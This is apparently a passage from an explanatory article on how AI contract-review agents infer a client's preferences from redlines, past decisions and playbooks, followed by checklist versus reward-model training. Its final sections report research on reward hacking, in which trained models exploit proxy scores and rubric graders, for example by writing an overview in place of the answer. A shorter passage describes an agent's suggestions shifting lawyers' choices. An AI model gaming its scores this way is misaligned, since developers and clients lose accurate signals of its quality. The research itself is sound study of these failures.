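Suppose the agent proposes a cap of six months' fees and the lawyer changes it to nine. If the agent treats the edit as an example to imitate, it learns to propose nine. If it treats the edit as a comparison, it learns that nine is better than six, but twelve might be better still. If it treats the amount of editing as a penalty, it learns that the first draft was somewhat wrong but not what to write instead. Imitation works well when people fix drafts completely, but if they only improve them partway, the agent learns to write drafts that still need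 fixing.

Misra and colleagues show that treating edits as comparisons fits the Bradley–Terry model, given one assumption about how people edit. Under that assumption, if an ideal agent for this lawyer would write clause B three times as often as clause A, the lawyer is three times as likely to change A into B as to change B into A. If the real agent drafts A and B equally often, B will then be the preferred clause in 75% of the pairs, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1. The assumption seems doubtful for contracts, because lawyers who want to keep their redlines small will leave many tolerable clauses alone, and the agent will record them as needing no change.

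Since no single reading is best for every user, Misra and colleagues trained a separate version of the model on each, plus one that combined imitation with comparisons. In use, the system tried every version once, then favoured whichever had needed the least editing on average, while giving extra weight to versions it had rarely tried. Across a range of settings, this did better than relying on any one reading, and the system adjusted when users differed from those in the training data. The tasks were adapted from the CIPHER study and again used a simulated user.

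### Turning comparisons into written principles

Edits show what somebody changed, but many records show only that somebody chose one text over another. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to turn such choices into a short list of principles. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, its constitution. The inverse method starts with the judgments and looks for a list that would reproduce them.

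For each pair, a language model proposes principles that might explain the choice. Software then groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model applies every remaining principle to all the pairs, and records either which text fits the principle better or that the principle doesn't apply. The software ranks the principles by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the best few.

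Suppose the invented company has 100 redlines. The principle "prefer a fixed sum to a cap that depends on fees already paid" applies to 40 of them and predicts the lawyer's choice correctly in 34 and incorrectly in 6, so it scores 28 and goes near the top of the list. "Keep data breaches outside the cap" applies to only six, because few suppliers edited that exception, and is right every time. By default, the method discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, so the list would omit the company's one non-negotiable term. Someone could lower the threshold, but they would first have to suspect that a principle was missing.

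Findeis and colleagues' most demanding test used AlpacaEval, a collection of people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. They reversed the choices, so the answer people liked less counted as the preferred one. The method learned principles from 65 reversed pairs and was tested on 65 new ones. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without the principles and 66% of the time with them. So a small record was enough to convey preferences that the model would usually have guessed wrong, although it still missed a third of the choices.

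The principles brought no real improvement on the original choices, because the model's defaults already matched most people's tastes. This suggests that learning from a client's record is most valuable when the client has unusual preferences, such as the invented company's refusal to let the cap cover data breaches.

A trained reward model did worse than the written principles on these small sets. Findeis and colleagues expect that one trained on far more data could do better, and they recommend considering it when accuracy matters more than understanding. A reward model may therefore suit a company with 60,000 redlines better than one with 60.

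The main advantage of written principles is that people can correct them. On the original AlpacaEval choices, some of the lists included a preference for wordy or redundant answers. The people who made the choices probably didn't intend this, but they had picked the wordier answer often enough for the pattern to show. Similarly, lawyers' redlines often lengthen clauses by adding protections, so a contract agent might wrongly conclude that the company likes long clauses. A lawyer reading a list of principles would see "prefer the longer clause" and delete it, whereas a reward model could learn the same preference without anyone noticing.

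The lawyer's review also adds evidence that isn't in the record. Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle can predict people's choices without being the reason for them, and that several different lists of principles can fit the same choices equally well. The software can't decide between those lists, but a lawyer can often say which principles the company follows and which only match its past choices by coincidence.

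Even a correct list may not settle what to do. Clifford and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original method, argue that a flat list of principles isn't a procedure for making decisions. "Make the smallest possible edit" and "keep data breaches outside the cap" are both sensible, but the list doesn't show which one prevails when the exception needs a new paragraph. A playbook settles such conflicts with its order of checks, and PolicyGuard settles them with a formula. *Democratic ICAI* addresses an earlier step by having several simulated personas debate each choice before anyone writes principles, so that competing reasons for the same choice reach the next stage.

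### Uber's redlining agent

Uber's lawyers use a system that combines learned decisions with fixed rules. *Scaling AI in Legal*, which Uber published on 8 October 2026, describes how the company built an agent to handle the changes clients make to its contracts. Uber negotiates thousands of contracts a year, and its lawyers kept seeing the same redlines and answering them for the same reasons.

The agent runs inside Microsoft Word. It reads the client's redlines, works out what the client wants, and recommends whether Uber should accept, reject or modify each one. It also drafts a comment explaining Uber's position and flags risky changes. A lawyer decides on every recommendation. Uber began work on the agent in early 2024, ran a pilot with its legal team in 2025 and went through four major iterations.

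The first version relied on playbook text. The legal team supplied its playbooks and some examples of past exchanges, and the software searched them for passages related to each redline and added those passages to the model's prompt. This is retrieval-augmented generation, a common way to give a model information it wasn't trained on. FORSMILE's *UberのAI契約レビュー「Legal Redlining Agent」* (2026), a detailed Japanese article on Uber's post, reports that the search missed relevant passages, the comments had the wrong tone, and the agent couldn't handle situations the playbooks didn't cover.

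Differences in wording explain the missed passages. A playbook might contain the sentence "We do not accept unlimited liability", while the client's redline only deletes the words "up to the amount of the fees". Both concern the same issue but share almost no words. Better search might have helped find these passages, but it couldn't have found guidance that nobody had written.

Uber then began to store its lawyers' decisions. For each redline, the system records what the lawyer decided, how the agent should have acted, the comment to the client and the final wording. It now holds thousands of these records. When a new redline arrives, the system searches for similar ones, filters them by facts about the contract and narrows them to about 20. A language model then removes any that don't fit what the client is trying to do this time. The system gives newer decisions more weight.

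The agent also tended to invent terms or depart from the contract's definitions when it wrote compromise wording, so Uber added a step in which the agent consults past decisions and rules before drafting. Its comments had been too forceful in some cases and too accommodating in others, so Uber's engineers now set the structure of the instructions on tone and its lawyers write the content. These instructions cover the purpose, the style and some sample openings.

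Uber kept its non-negotiable terms out of this learning process and handles them with a rule engine, ordinary software that gives the same answer every time. Lawyers attach the rules to the sentences in Uber's template that matter most or that clients often change.

The reason for the split is clearest when the record contains an exception. Suppose the invented company once let a cap cover data breaches because the supplier was about to go out of business and a director approved the deal. An agent that retrieves past decisions could treat that contract as a precedent and accept the same term from another supplier. A fixed rule would block the term regardless of the record. But a fixed rule doesn't learn, so someone has to update it if the company changes its policy.

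The design also depends on Uber's bargaining position. Uber sends out its own template, so its lawyers know in advance which sentences to attach rules to. The invented company receives contracts written by suppliers, so its rules would have to cover liability clauses in wording nobody at the company had seen before. Applying them would require the interpretation that fixed rules were supposed to avoid.

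Uber reports that average review time has fallen by more than 20% since its legal team started using the agent, and that 91% of the agent's decisions are accurate. Uber doesn't explain in the post how it measured accuracy, how many decisions it checked or what it compared them with. If the standard was the lawyer's final decision, agreement may have been higher because the lawyer had already seen the agent's recommendation. As with PolicyGuard, it would also help to know how well a reviewer would score by always giving the most common answer.

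Uber also does not give separate figures for each iteration, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the stored decisions contributed. The agent's history is better evidence of the problems that come up when a company tries to build such a system than of how well the finished system works.

### How fast old decisions should fade

According to FORSMILE, Uber gives recent decisions more weight by using a half-life of 365 days, a setting it can change. A decision loses half its weight every year:

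weight = 0.5^(age in days ÷ 365)

A decision made today has a weight of 1, and one made 730 days ago has a weight of 0.25. Suppose the invented company accepted a cap of nine months' fees three times 730 days ago and refused the same cap today. The three acceptances have a combined weight of 0.75, so the refusal outweighs them.

Waiting won't change that result. A year from now, the refusal will weigh 0.5 and the acceptances 0.375, the same ratio as today. Only a new decision or a different half-life can change it. If the company set the half-life at 500 days, the acceptances would weigh about 1.09 today and outweigh the refusal. Uber's agent gives its retrieved decisions to a language model, which may not simply add up the weights, but someone still has to choose a half-life, and that choice affects whether past acceptances or refusals prevail.

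Whether the refusal should outweigh the older decisions depends on why the lawyer refused. The refusal is the better guide if the company has become more cautious, but the older decisions are better if the lawyer refused because this one supplier looked likely to go bankrupt. A decision's age is sometimes a poor substitute for knowing the reason behind it. Suppose the company's insurance cover fell from $3 million to $2 million yesterday. A decision from 30 days ago still has a weight of 0.94, although it relied on cover that no longer exists. A sound decision about payroll software from four years ago has a weight of only 0.06, so recent decisions about ordinary software could displace it from the retrieved examples.

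Thomson Reuters describes an alternative in an article on memory for legal agents. Some systems record when each fact was true and mark it invalid, rather than deleting it, when it stops being true. If the company linked its decisions to the insurance policy behind them, the change of policy would invalidate all of them at once, however recent, without affecting the payroll decision. But the lawyers would have to record what each decision relied on, while fading by age needs only the date, which is probably why it is attractive.

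### From old contracts to new playbooks

Contract software companies are building both kinds of learning into their products. Ironclad has announced Precedents, a feature of its contract agent that will show lawyers reviewing a clause similar language from contracts their company has already signed. The legal team chooses which contracts the agent may draw on, so the team can leave out deals it regrets. Ironclad presents the playbook as the position a company intends to take and precedent as what it has accepted before, and the lawyer will see both together.

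Workday's *Agentic Contract Review and Redlining Is Here* describes more ambitious tools, still in development, that draft a playbook from existing contracts and policy notes, including the preferred and fallback language. Workday is building them because, it says, its customers struggle to write playbooks for all the kinds of contract they sign, and struggle even more to keep them up to date. Much of the knowledge stays in old contracts and people's heads.

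The quality of such a draft depends on what the client uploads. Suppose the invented company supplies 20 signed software contracts. Five have a cap of 24 months' fees, 13 have 12 months and two have nine. From these alone, a tool would probably make 12 months the standard position because it is the most common, and the agent would then open every negotiation by asking for less than the lawyers do. If the company also supplies the earlier drafts, which show that the lawyers asked for 24 months each time and usually settled for 12, the tool can make 24 months the standard position and 12 the fallback.

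The two nine-month caps could be a further fallback or exceptions that somebody approved, and the contracts don't show which. All 20 contracts may also keep data breaches outside the cap. The company might consider that term non-negotiable, or it might give it up for a large enough discount that no supplier has ever offered. A lawyer can answer both questions in a minute, so it makes sense for the tool to ask before it writes the entry. More uploads won't necessarily show whether the company wanted the terms it signed.

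Workday is also developing reports on how closely a company's staff follow their playbook. If the invented company's lawyers began accepting nine months in a third of new contracts, such a report would show it. Someone would then have to decide whether to change the rule or tell the lawyers to follow it.

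## Why past decisions can misstate what a client wants

Suppose the invented company has 100 signed software contracts. The supplier's liability cap is 12 months' fees in 80 of them and 24 months' fees in the other 20. The company could have ended up with these same contracts whether it has no preference between the caps or wants 24 months. If it has no preference, its lawyers may sign whatever cap the supplier's draft contains, and four in five suppliers offer 12 months. If it wants 24 months, it may ask every supplier for that cap, but only one in five agrees.

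If the company doesn't mind, the agent should accept 12 months in the next negotiation and close the deal, but if the company wants 24, the agent should ask for it. An agent that wrongly assumes the company doesn't mind will miss the 20 suppliers in the next 100 who would have agreed to 24 months, each of whom would have provided another $500,000 of cover on a $500,000 contract. An agent that wrongly assumes the company wants 24 months will waste a round of negotiation with each of the other 80.

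Economists call this an identification problem. Different preferences lead to the same choices, so more data of the same kind, such as another thousand signed contracts with the same split, wouldn't help the agent tell which preferences the client has.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

First drafts help a great deal in showing what a client wants. Suppose lawyers who want 24 months ask for it in 90% of their first drafts, and lawyers who don't mind ask for it in 10%, perhaps out of habit. An agent that starts with even odds and finds one first draft asking for 24 months should put the odds at 9 to 1 that the company wants it. A second such draft, if independent of the first, raises the odds to 81 to 1.

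But asking for 24 months may also be a tactic. Zacks (2015) argues in *Contract Review* that lawyers put extreme positions in a first draft because the opening figure pulls the other side towards it, an effect known as anchoring. The company might be content with 12 months and ask for 24 to make sure of getting 12.

Rejected offers can show how much a client values a contract term. If a company refused a supplier's offer to raise the cap from 12 months to 24 for an extra $15,000 a year, the added cover was worth less than that to the company. If it paid another supplier $10,000 for the same change on a similar deal, the value is between $10,000 and $15,000.

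Abandoned deals show where the company's minimum is, but an archive of signed contracts leaves them out. If the company abandoned six purchases because the supplier wouldn't go above nine months, then 12 months looks like a real limit. If no supplier ever offered less than 12, nobody has tested the limit. Stated reasons are the easiest evidence to get. An email reading "12 is fine, we could replace them in a week" explains a decision that the redlines don't, although people sometimes give a more respectable reason than the true one.

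Even the signed contracts contain more information than a count of their caps. The lawyers probably asked for the 24-month caps if these are mostly in contracts with small suppliers that needed the business, but probably just accepted them if the suppliers' standard form already offers 24 months.

### The general result

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer preferences from sequences of choices, one in economics and one in computer science. Researchers in both fields usually assume that people choose actions to maximise their total reward, where the reward is a number for how much they value each step. These researchers have found that many different rewards lead to the same behaviour.

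There is even a recipe for producing them. Take the true reward r, and let h be any function that gives each situation a number. Then this new reward makes the same choices best:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to situation s′, and β discounts later rewards. For each action, the formula adds the expected h of the next situation and subtracts the h of the current one. Over a series of steps, these adjustments cancel out.

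Suppose a 24-month cap is worth 10 points to the company, asking for it takes lawyers' time worth 1 point, and suppliers agree 20% of the time. Ignoring the discount, asking is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 point, so the company asks. Let h be 10 for a contract with a 24-month cap and zero for everything else. The new reward gives 2 points for asking and nothing for the cap, so asking is still worth 2 − 1 = 1 point. A company that only likes to be seen asking would therefore behave the same way as one that wants the cap.

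The difference appears when circumstances change. If suppliers become tougher and only 5% agree, a company that wants the cover expects to gain 0.5 points from asking, which is less than what it loses by asking, so it stops, while a company that likes asking continues. Rawat and Rust warn that an inferred reward can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions for new conditions.

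Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching that person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. The company may already have such data, because large suppliers almost never agree to 24 months and small ones often do. An agent can check whether the lawyers ask both for 24 months.

Reward models trained on comparisons have a similar limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that comparisons identify only differences in reward, and only within the range of options somebody compared, so a model's score for any other trade is a guess.

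### When the client also makes mistakes

In the examples so far, the company pursues its aims competently. Real lawyers overlook things and give in too early, so an observer has to work out their mistakes as well as their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't separate mistakes from wishes. They model a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, biases and mistakes included. The observer sees only the actions, and if any planner is possible, every reward can be paired with a planner that produces those actions.

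Suppose an observer knew what the company's lawyers would do in every possible negotiation. All of these explanations would still fit:

- The lawyers want strong protection for the company and pursue it fairly well, with some lapses.
- They want nothing and follow fixed habits.
- They want to take exactly the actions they take, and do so perfectly.
- They want weak protection and are so bad at negotiating that they keep getting the opposite.

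Watching the lawyers in more environments wouldn't necessarily help, because the absurd explanations predict their behaviour there too.

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and find that choosing the simplest doesn't rule out the absurd explanations. Adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, turns a program for the sensible explanation into a program for its opposite, so the two are almost equally long. The "fixed habits" explanation needs little more than a description of the habits, which every other explanation also has to reproduce. Acting on the wrong explanation could turn out badly for the client. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that whatever a helper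 does, there is some reward under which it falls short by at least half the greatest possible amount.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. They present this as a conjecture, and it is a weaker part of their argument, because if wishes and lapses actually produce the lawyers' behaviour, describing them might also be the shortest way to describe that behaviour. But even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation and its opposite are almost equally simple, so comparing their simplicity can't establish whether the company wants high caps or low ones.

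In practice, nobody reviews contracts without assumptions. If an agent assumes that a company's lawyers usually try to protect it and do better than chance, it can rule out that they secretly want weak protection. Armstrong and Mindermann don't dispute this. People judge one another's aims all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this sort, and Armstrong and Mindermann end their paper hoping that a minimal set of such assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest one such assumption, that people sensibly use their limited time and attention. An agent that assumed this would treat a clause missed late at night as a lapse and give more weight to a decision that took a lawyer a week.

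In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can learn from the choices of a person who is still discovering what they like. They first assumed only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, where regret is the difference between what the best choice would have earned throughout and what the person's choices earned. Under this assumption, an observer can do nearly as well as the person by treating the person's latest choice as the best one, but no method can guarantee learning how much the person values each option. For that, the researchers needed to assume that the person's estimates converge on the truth and that the probability of each choice rises exponentially with its estimated value, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

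For the invented company, the weaker result is enough to open a negotiation, since the agent only needs to know that 24 months is better than 12. If a supplier offers 24 months for an extra $100,000 a year, the agent also needs to know whether the extra 12 months are worth that much to the company.

A company can also collect data that reduce the need for stronger assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes observing people on tasks where the reward is already known. For example, the company's lawyers could redline ten practice contracts, each with a stated goal, and a model could learn how these lawyers turn a goal into an edit, including the mistakes they usually make. Some mistakes come from false beliefs, such as believing the company is still insured when it isn't. The model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers beliefs and biases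 together with preferences. After only a few choices, the model often could not single out one explanation, and neither could the people who judged the same behaviour.

### Instructions, intentions and preferences

Even an agent that read a client's choices perfectly would need to know whether to follow them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could follow. The scheduling contract discussed earlier shows how they differ, because its 24-month cap satisfied the playbook but left the company exposed to a $0.9 million loss.

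| What the agent follows | What it does with the scheduling contract |
|---|---|
| Instructions: what the client told it to do | Accepts, because the playbook allows 24 months |
| Expressed intentions: what the client meant | Objects, because the rule was supposed to keep losses to $0.5 million |
| Revealed preferences: what the client's behaviour suggests | Accepts, if the company has signed similar contracts before |
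| Informed preferences: what the client would want if rational and informed | Does what the company would choose if it knew about the $0.9 million |

Gabriel goes on to consider a person's interests and moral values, which matter less for a liability cap.

Several of Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences apply to contracts. One is the identification problem. Another is that choices are reliable evidence only about situations people have faced, so they are a poor guide to emergencies. If the company has never had a payroll failure, its archive can't show what it would want after one. People also choose things that harm them because they don't know the consequences, and many signed scheduling contracts may repeat the same oversight.

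Preferences also adapt to what is available. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who have had few opportunities and come to accept less than they otherwise would. Sen was writing about deprivation, which is far more serious, but something similar can happen to a purchasing department. Suppose the lawyers ask 50 suppliers for 24 months, hear "no" from 40 and stop asking. Their later redlines will look like those of a company that doesn't mind going without it. An agent that learns from those redlines won't ask either, so it won't find out if suppliers become more willing to agree.

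Informed preferences are close to the hypothetical approval that faithful delegation requires. Gabriel objects that someone has to correct the client's actual choices, and observation alone doesn't determine the correction. An agent could easily mistake its own opinion of a sensible liability cap for what an informed client would want. Faithful delegation reduces this danger by limiting the agent's authority. Even if the agent is sure that an informed company would insist on a higher cap, it may escalate the contract but may not abandon the purchase.

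### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as fundamental. A preference only ranks one option above another. People construct that ranking from reasons and values, and it is hard to predict what they would want in a new case without knowing those reasons.

Suppose two of the company's lawyers each accept a 12-month cap. One accepts it because the company could replace the supplier within a week, and the other because a holiday starts tomorrow. Their redlines are identical. Then the company buys payroll software, which would take months to replace. The first lawyer's reason now favours a higher cap, while the second lawyer's has no bearing on what the cap should be.

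Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages: people evaluate the options by separate standards, weigh those standards against one another where they can, and then decide. But the company may never have formed a view on how many days of delay an extra 12 months of cover is worth. A reward model would still score both options, and those scores would imply an exchange rate that nobody at the company had chosen.

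Their alternative is for AI systems to follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Employees and lawyers already work under such standards. A lawyer has to read the annexes even if she finds them tedious, and negotiate hard for the client even if she likes the supplier's sales team. An agent trained on a lawyer's redlines shouldn't learn to skip annexes, even if the lawyer always did.

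A role's standards leave many choices open, though. They require a lawyer to tell the company that it could lose $0.9 million, but they don't determine whether the company should accept that risk to get the tool sooner. That choice belongs to the client, so the agent still needs to know the client's preferences.

### Whose preference the contracts record

A company's archive mixes the choices of many people. Suppose lawyers negotiated 40 of the 100 contracts and obtained 24 months in 16 of them, while purchasing managers negotiated the other 60 and obtained it in four. The lawyers succeeded 40% of the time and the managers about 7%, so the overall rate of 20% describes neither group. An agent that learned from the whole archive would partly imitate people who may have had no instructions about liability.

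Contracts the company signs as a seller have the same problem. A salesperson who needs one more deal before the end of the quarter may accept a customer's cap that the finance director would have refused. Zacks argues that tight deadlines, payment per deal and the wish not to seem obstructive can also make lawyers review contracts less thoroughly. The article doesn't measure how often this happens.

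Experiments suggest that the starting draft affects how much people value a contract term. In *Inertia and Preference in Contract Negotiation* (1998), Korobkin asked law students to advise a fictional delivery company on a clause limiting its liability for late packages. When he told them that the law already limited liability, the minimum they would accept to give up the limit averaged $6.96 per package. When he told them that the company would have to negotiate for the same limit, the maximum they would pay averaged $4.46. In a similar exercise about excusing the company when delivery became impracticable, the corresponding averages were $188,000 and $56,000.

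Korobkin thinks this happens because people expect to regret a bad result more if their own action caused it, so they favour whatever term applies if they do nothing. He argues that people favour terms in a first draft or standard form for the same reason. If so, the invented company's lawyers will look less interested in 24 months when the supplier's draft has 12 than they would if their own template had 24. The experiments used small groups of students in imaginary negotiations, so the size of the effect may be different for practising lawyers. Still, an agent learning from old contracts should at least know who wrote each first draft and who approved the final version.

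### Preferences that change

If a new finance director lowers the acceptable loss from $0.5 million to $0.25 million, the agent should follow the new policy because an authorised person made the change.

A gradual shift that nobody decided on is harder to interpret, especially if the agent helped cause it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak. The wording of a question can also change the answer. A lawyer with no firm opinion on liability caps could therefore come to prefer 12 months because an agent keeps suggesting it.

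The agent's suggestions can distort the record even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose the lawyers, on their own, would ask for 24 months in 60% of contracts. The agent always suggests 12. In half the contracts the lawyers are busy and accept the suggestion, and in the other half they decide for themselves. They will then ask for 24 months in only 30% of contracts. An agent that learns from these decisions will conclude that the company usually prefers 12 and keep suggesting it.

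The company can detect this by having lawyers choose a position on some contracts before they see the agent's suggestion. It should also mark which past decisions began as the agent's suggestions, so that the agent doesn't treat them as independent evidence of what the company wants.

### Playbooks that nobody enforces

Written rules can misstate a client's wishes too. Another company might have the same 100 contracts and a playbook that calls a cap of 24 months non-negotiable. An agent that obeyed the playbook would have refused 80 of the 100 deals. The managers may have written down an ideal they never expected anyone to enforce. They may have wanted their negotiators to sound firm, which would make the rule an anchor of the kind Zacks describes. Or they may have meant the rule, and their staff have been ignoring it.

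The right correction depends on which explanation is true. If 24 months is an ideal or an anchor, the managers should relabel it as the standard position and add the real minimum as a fallback. If they meant it as a rule, they should get their staff to follow it. The agent can't choose between these corrections by counting contracts, because frequent breaches don't show that anyone with authority has withdrawn the rule.

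Some gap between a playbook and signed contracts is normal. The people who write a playbook aren't negotiating with a supplier, so they can ask for more than they expect to get, while every signed contract also reflects what the supplier wanted. The first company's standard position of 24 months is consistent with an archive full of 12-month caps if it wants 24 and is willing to settle for 12.

That agreement is useful only if the playbook comes from a separate source. If software drafted it from the same 100 contracts by choosing the most common cap, a lawyer might take the rule as confirmation that the company doesn't mind 12 months, even though the software had only counted the contracts where the question came up.

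## Checklists and learned reward models in training

Developers can use instructions and examples to train a model, as well as to guide the agent while it works. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Training requires more answers than people can grade, so the score usually comes from a reward model trained on comparisons between answers, or from a language model that grades each answer against a written checklist, also called a rubric.

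Few clients train their own models, but the agents they buy have the habits that developers rewarded in training. Training also allows an unusually direct comparison of checklists and learned reward models, because researchers can keep the model, the requests and the procedure the same and change only the source of the score.

### Checklist feedback, step by step

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in training. Its method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, uses a separate checklist for each of 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. Four small models first answer the request, with varying success. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then reads their answers and writes the checklist, which consists of yes-or-no questions about the ways an answer could fail, each with a weight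 from 0 to 100.

The sample answers matter because a checklist written from the request alone may only restate it. Training on such checklists slightly lowered the model's score on IFEval, one of the tests described below.

Next, the model in training writes two answers to the request. For each question, the larger model grades each answer 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the method averages the grades. If a program can answer a question exactly, such as whether the text contains a certain word, the larger model also writes that program. The method then averages the program's result, 0 or 100, with the model's grade.

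Suppose the request is to raise a liability cap to 24 months' fees in a single sentence. The grades might look like this:

| Question | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cap at least 24 months' fees? | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Is the clause one sentence long? | 50 | 90 | 100 |
| Weighted average | | 90 | 47 |

Answer A is preferred. The method keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question. It then trains on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one without a reward model.

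### The comparison with reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained other copies in much the same way but used a published reward model, Skywork or ArmoRM, to pick the better answer. For one more copy, they used the 72B model to grade answers with nearly the same prompt but no checklist.

| Source of the score | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
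|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| 72B model without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| 72B model with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers meet the constraints in a request. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use ordinary requests and measure how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's.

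Only the checklists improved all five results. Their score of 84.1 on InFoBench is barely above ArmoRM's 83.5, though, and Skywork did much better on AlpacaEval. Perhaps Skywork had learned what people generally like in an answer, while the checklists recorded what each person had asked for. The results on FollowBench's content constraints, such as an instruction to consider inflation when answering a question about interest rates, fit that explanation. Checklists raised the success rate on these constraints from 60.0% to 66.4%, while Skywork lowered it to 52.8%. A client's instructions for a particular deal are mostly content constraints.

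The clearest evidence for checklists comes from the copy trained without one. The same 72B model graded that copy's answers, but the copy scored below the starting model on every test in the table. As in the PolicyGuard experiment, a model judged better when it answered narrow questions.

The paper's title claims more than the experiment supports. The researchers tested only small Qwen models, DPO, and two general-purpose reward models built by others. The model that graded answers against the checklists had 72 billion parameters, while the reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, had 27 billion and 8 billion. When the researchers started from a version of Qwen that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, checklists no longer improved results on every test. On RewardBench, which tests whether a scoring method can pick the better of two answers, the reward models did better overall, and on safety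 questions Skywork scored 93.0 against 71.4 for checklists. The experiment included no reward model trained on one client's choices, so it doesn't show whether a company with thousands of redlines should turn them into a checklist or a reward model.

The company might not have to choose between a written checklist and learned judgment. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained one model to write a rubric for each request and another to choose between two answers by that rubric. Both models learned from comparisons, earning a reward when the choice matched a known preference. In a rerun on the same Qwen model, checklist feedback raised the InFoBench score from 76.0 to 81.5, while the learned rubrics raised it to 83.7. The learned rubrics also reached 47.1 on AlpacaEval, above Skywork's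 44.8.

### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model only estimates what people want, and a model trained hard enough on that estimate can start to produce worse answers that still score well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its choices. When they optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

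In the simplest version, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the improvement over the starting model, and d, the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence, is how far the chosen answers have moved from what that model would normally write. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the improvement is gone. The researchers chose the formula using results from picking among up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve, R = d(α − β log d).

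The fall in true quality suggests that the proxy is systematically wrong about the unusual answers that optimisation finds. Random errors don't easily explain it. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Then, as the score rises, quality still improves, on average by half as much.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, so the invented company's 100 redlines would have been far too few. The threshold may be lower for today's models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far developers can safely train on a given set of comparisons, a related question that earlier work left open.

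Over-optimisation can occur even without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it in DPO and similar methods. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that any practical score compresses many qualities into a few, so answers of very different quality can get the same score, and training favours whichever are easiest to produce. This applies to written checklists as much as to reward models.

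### Over-optimising a checklist

Viswanathan and colleagues saw a mild case of this in their early experiments, when models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. In response, they added one requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight: the answer must address the request directly, avoid excessive or off-topic material, and use a suitable tone.

Longer training on checklists produces the same rise and fall as training on a reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as grader. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science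 questions, the score from the stronger model fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

A gap like this can come from grading errors or an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They checked the grader's verdicts with a panel of three leading models. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited items early in training and 65% later. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part item. With a stronger grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

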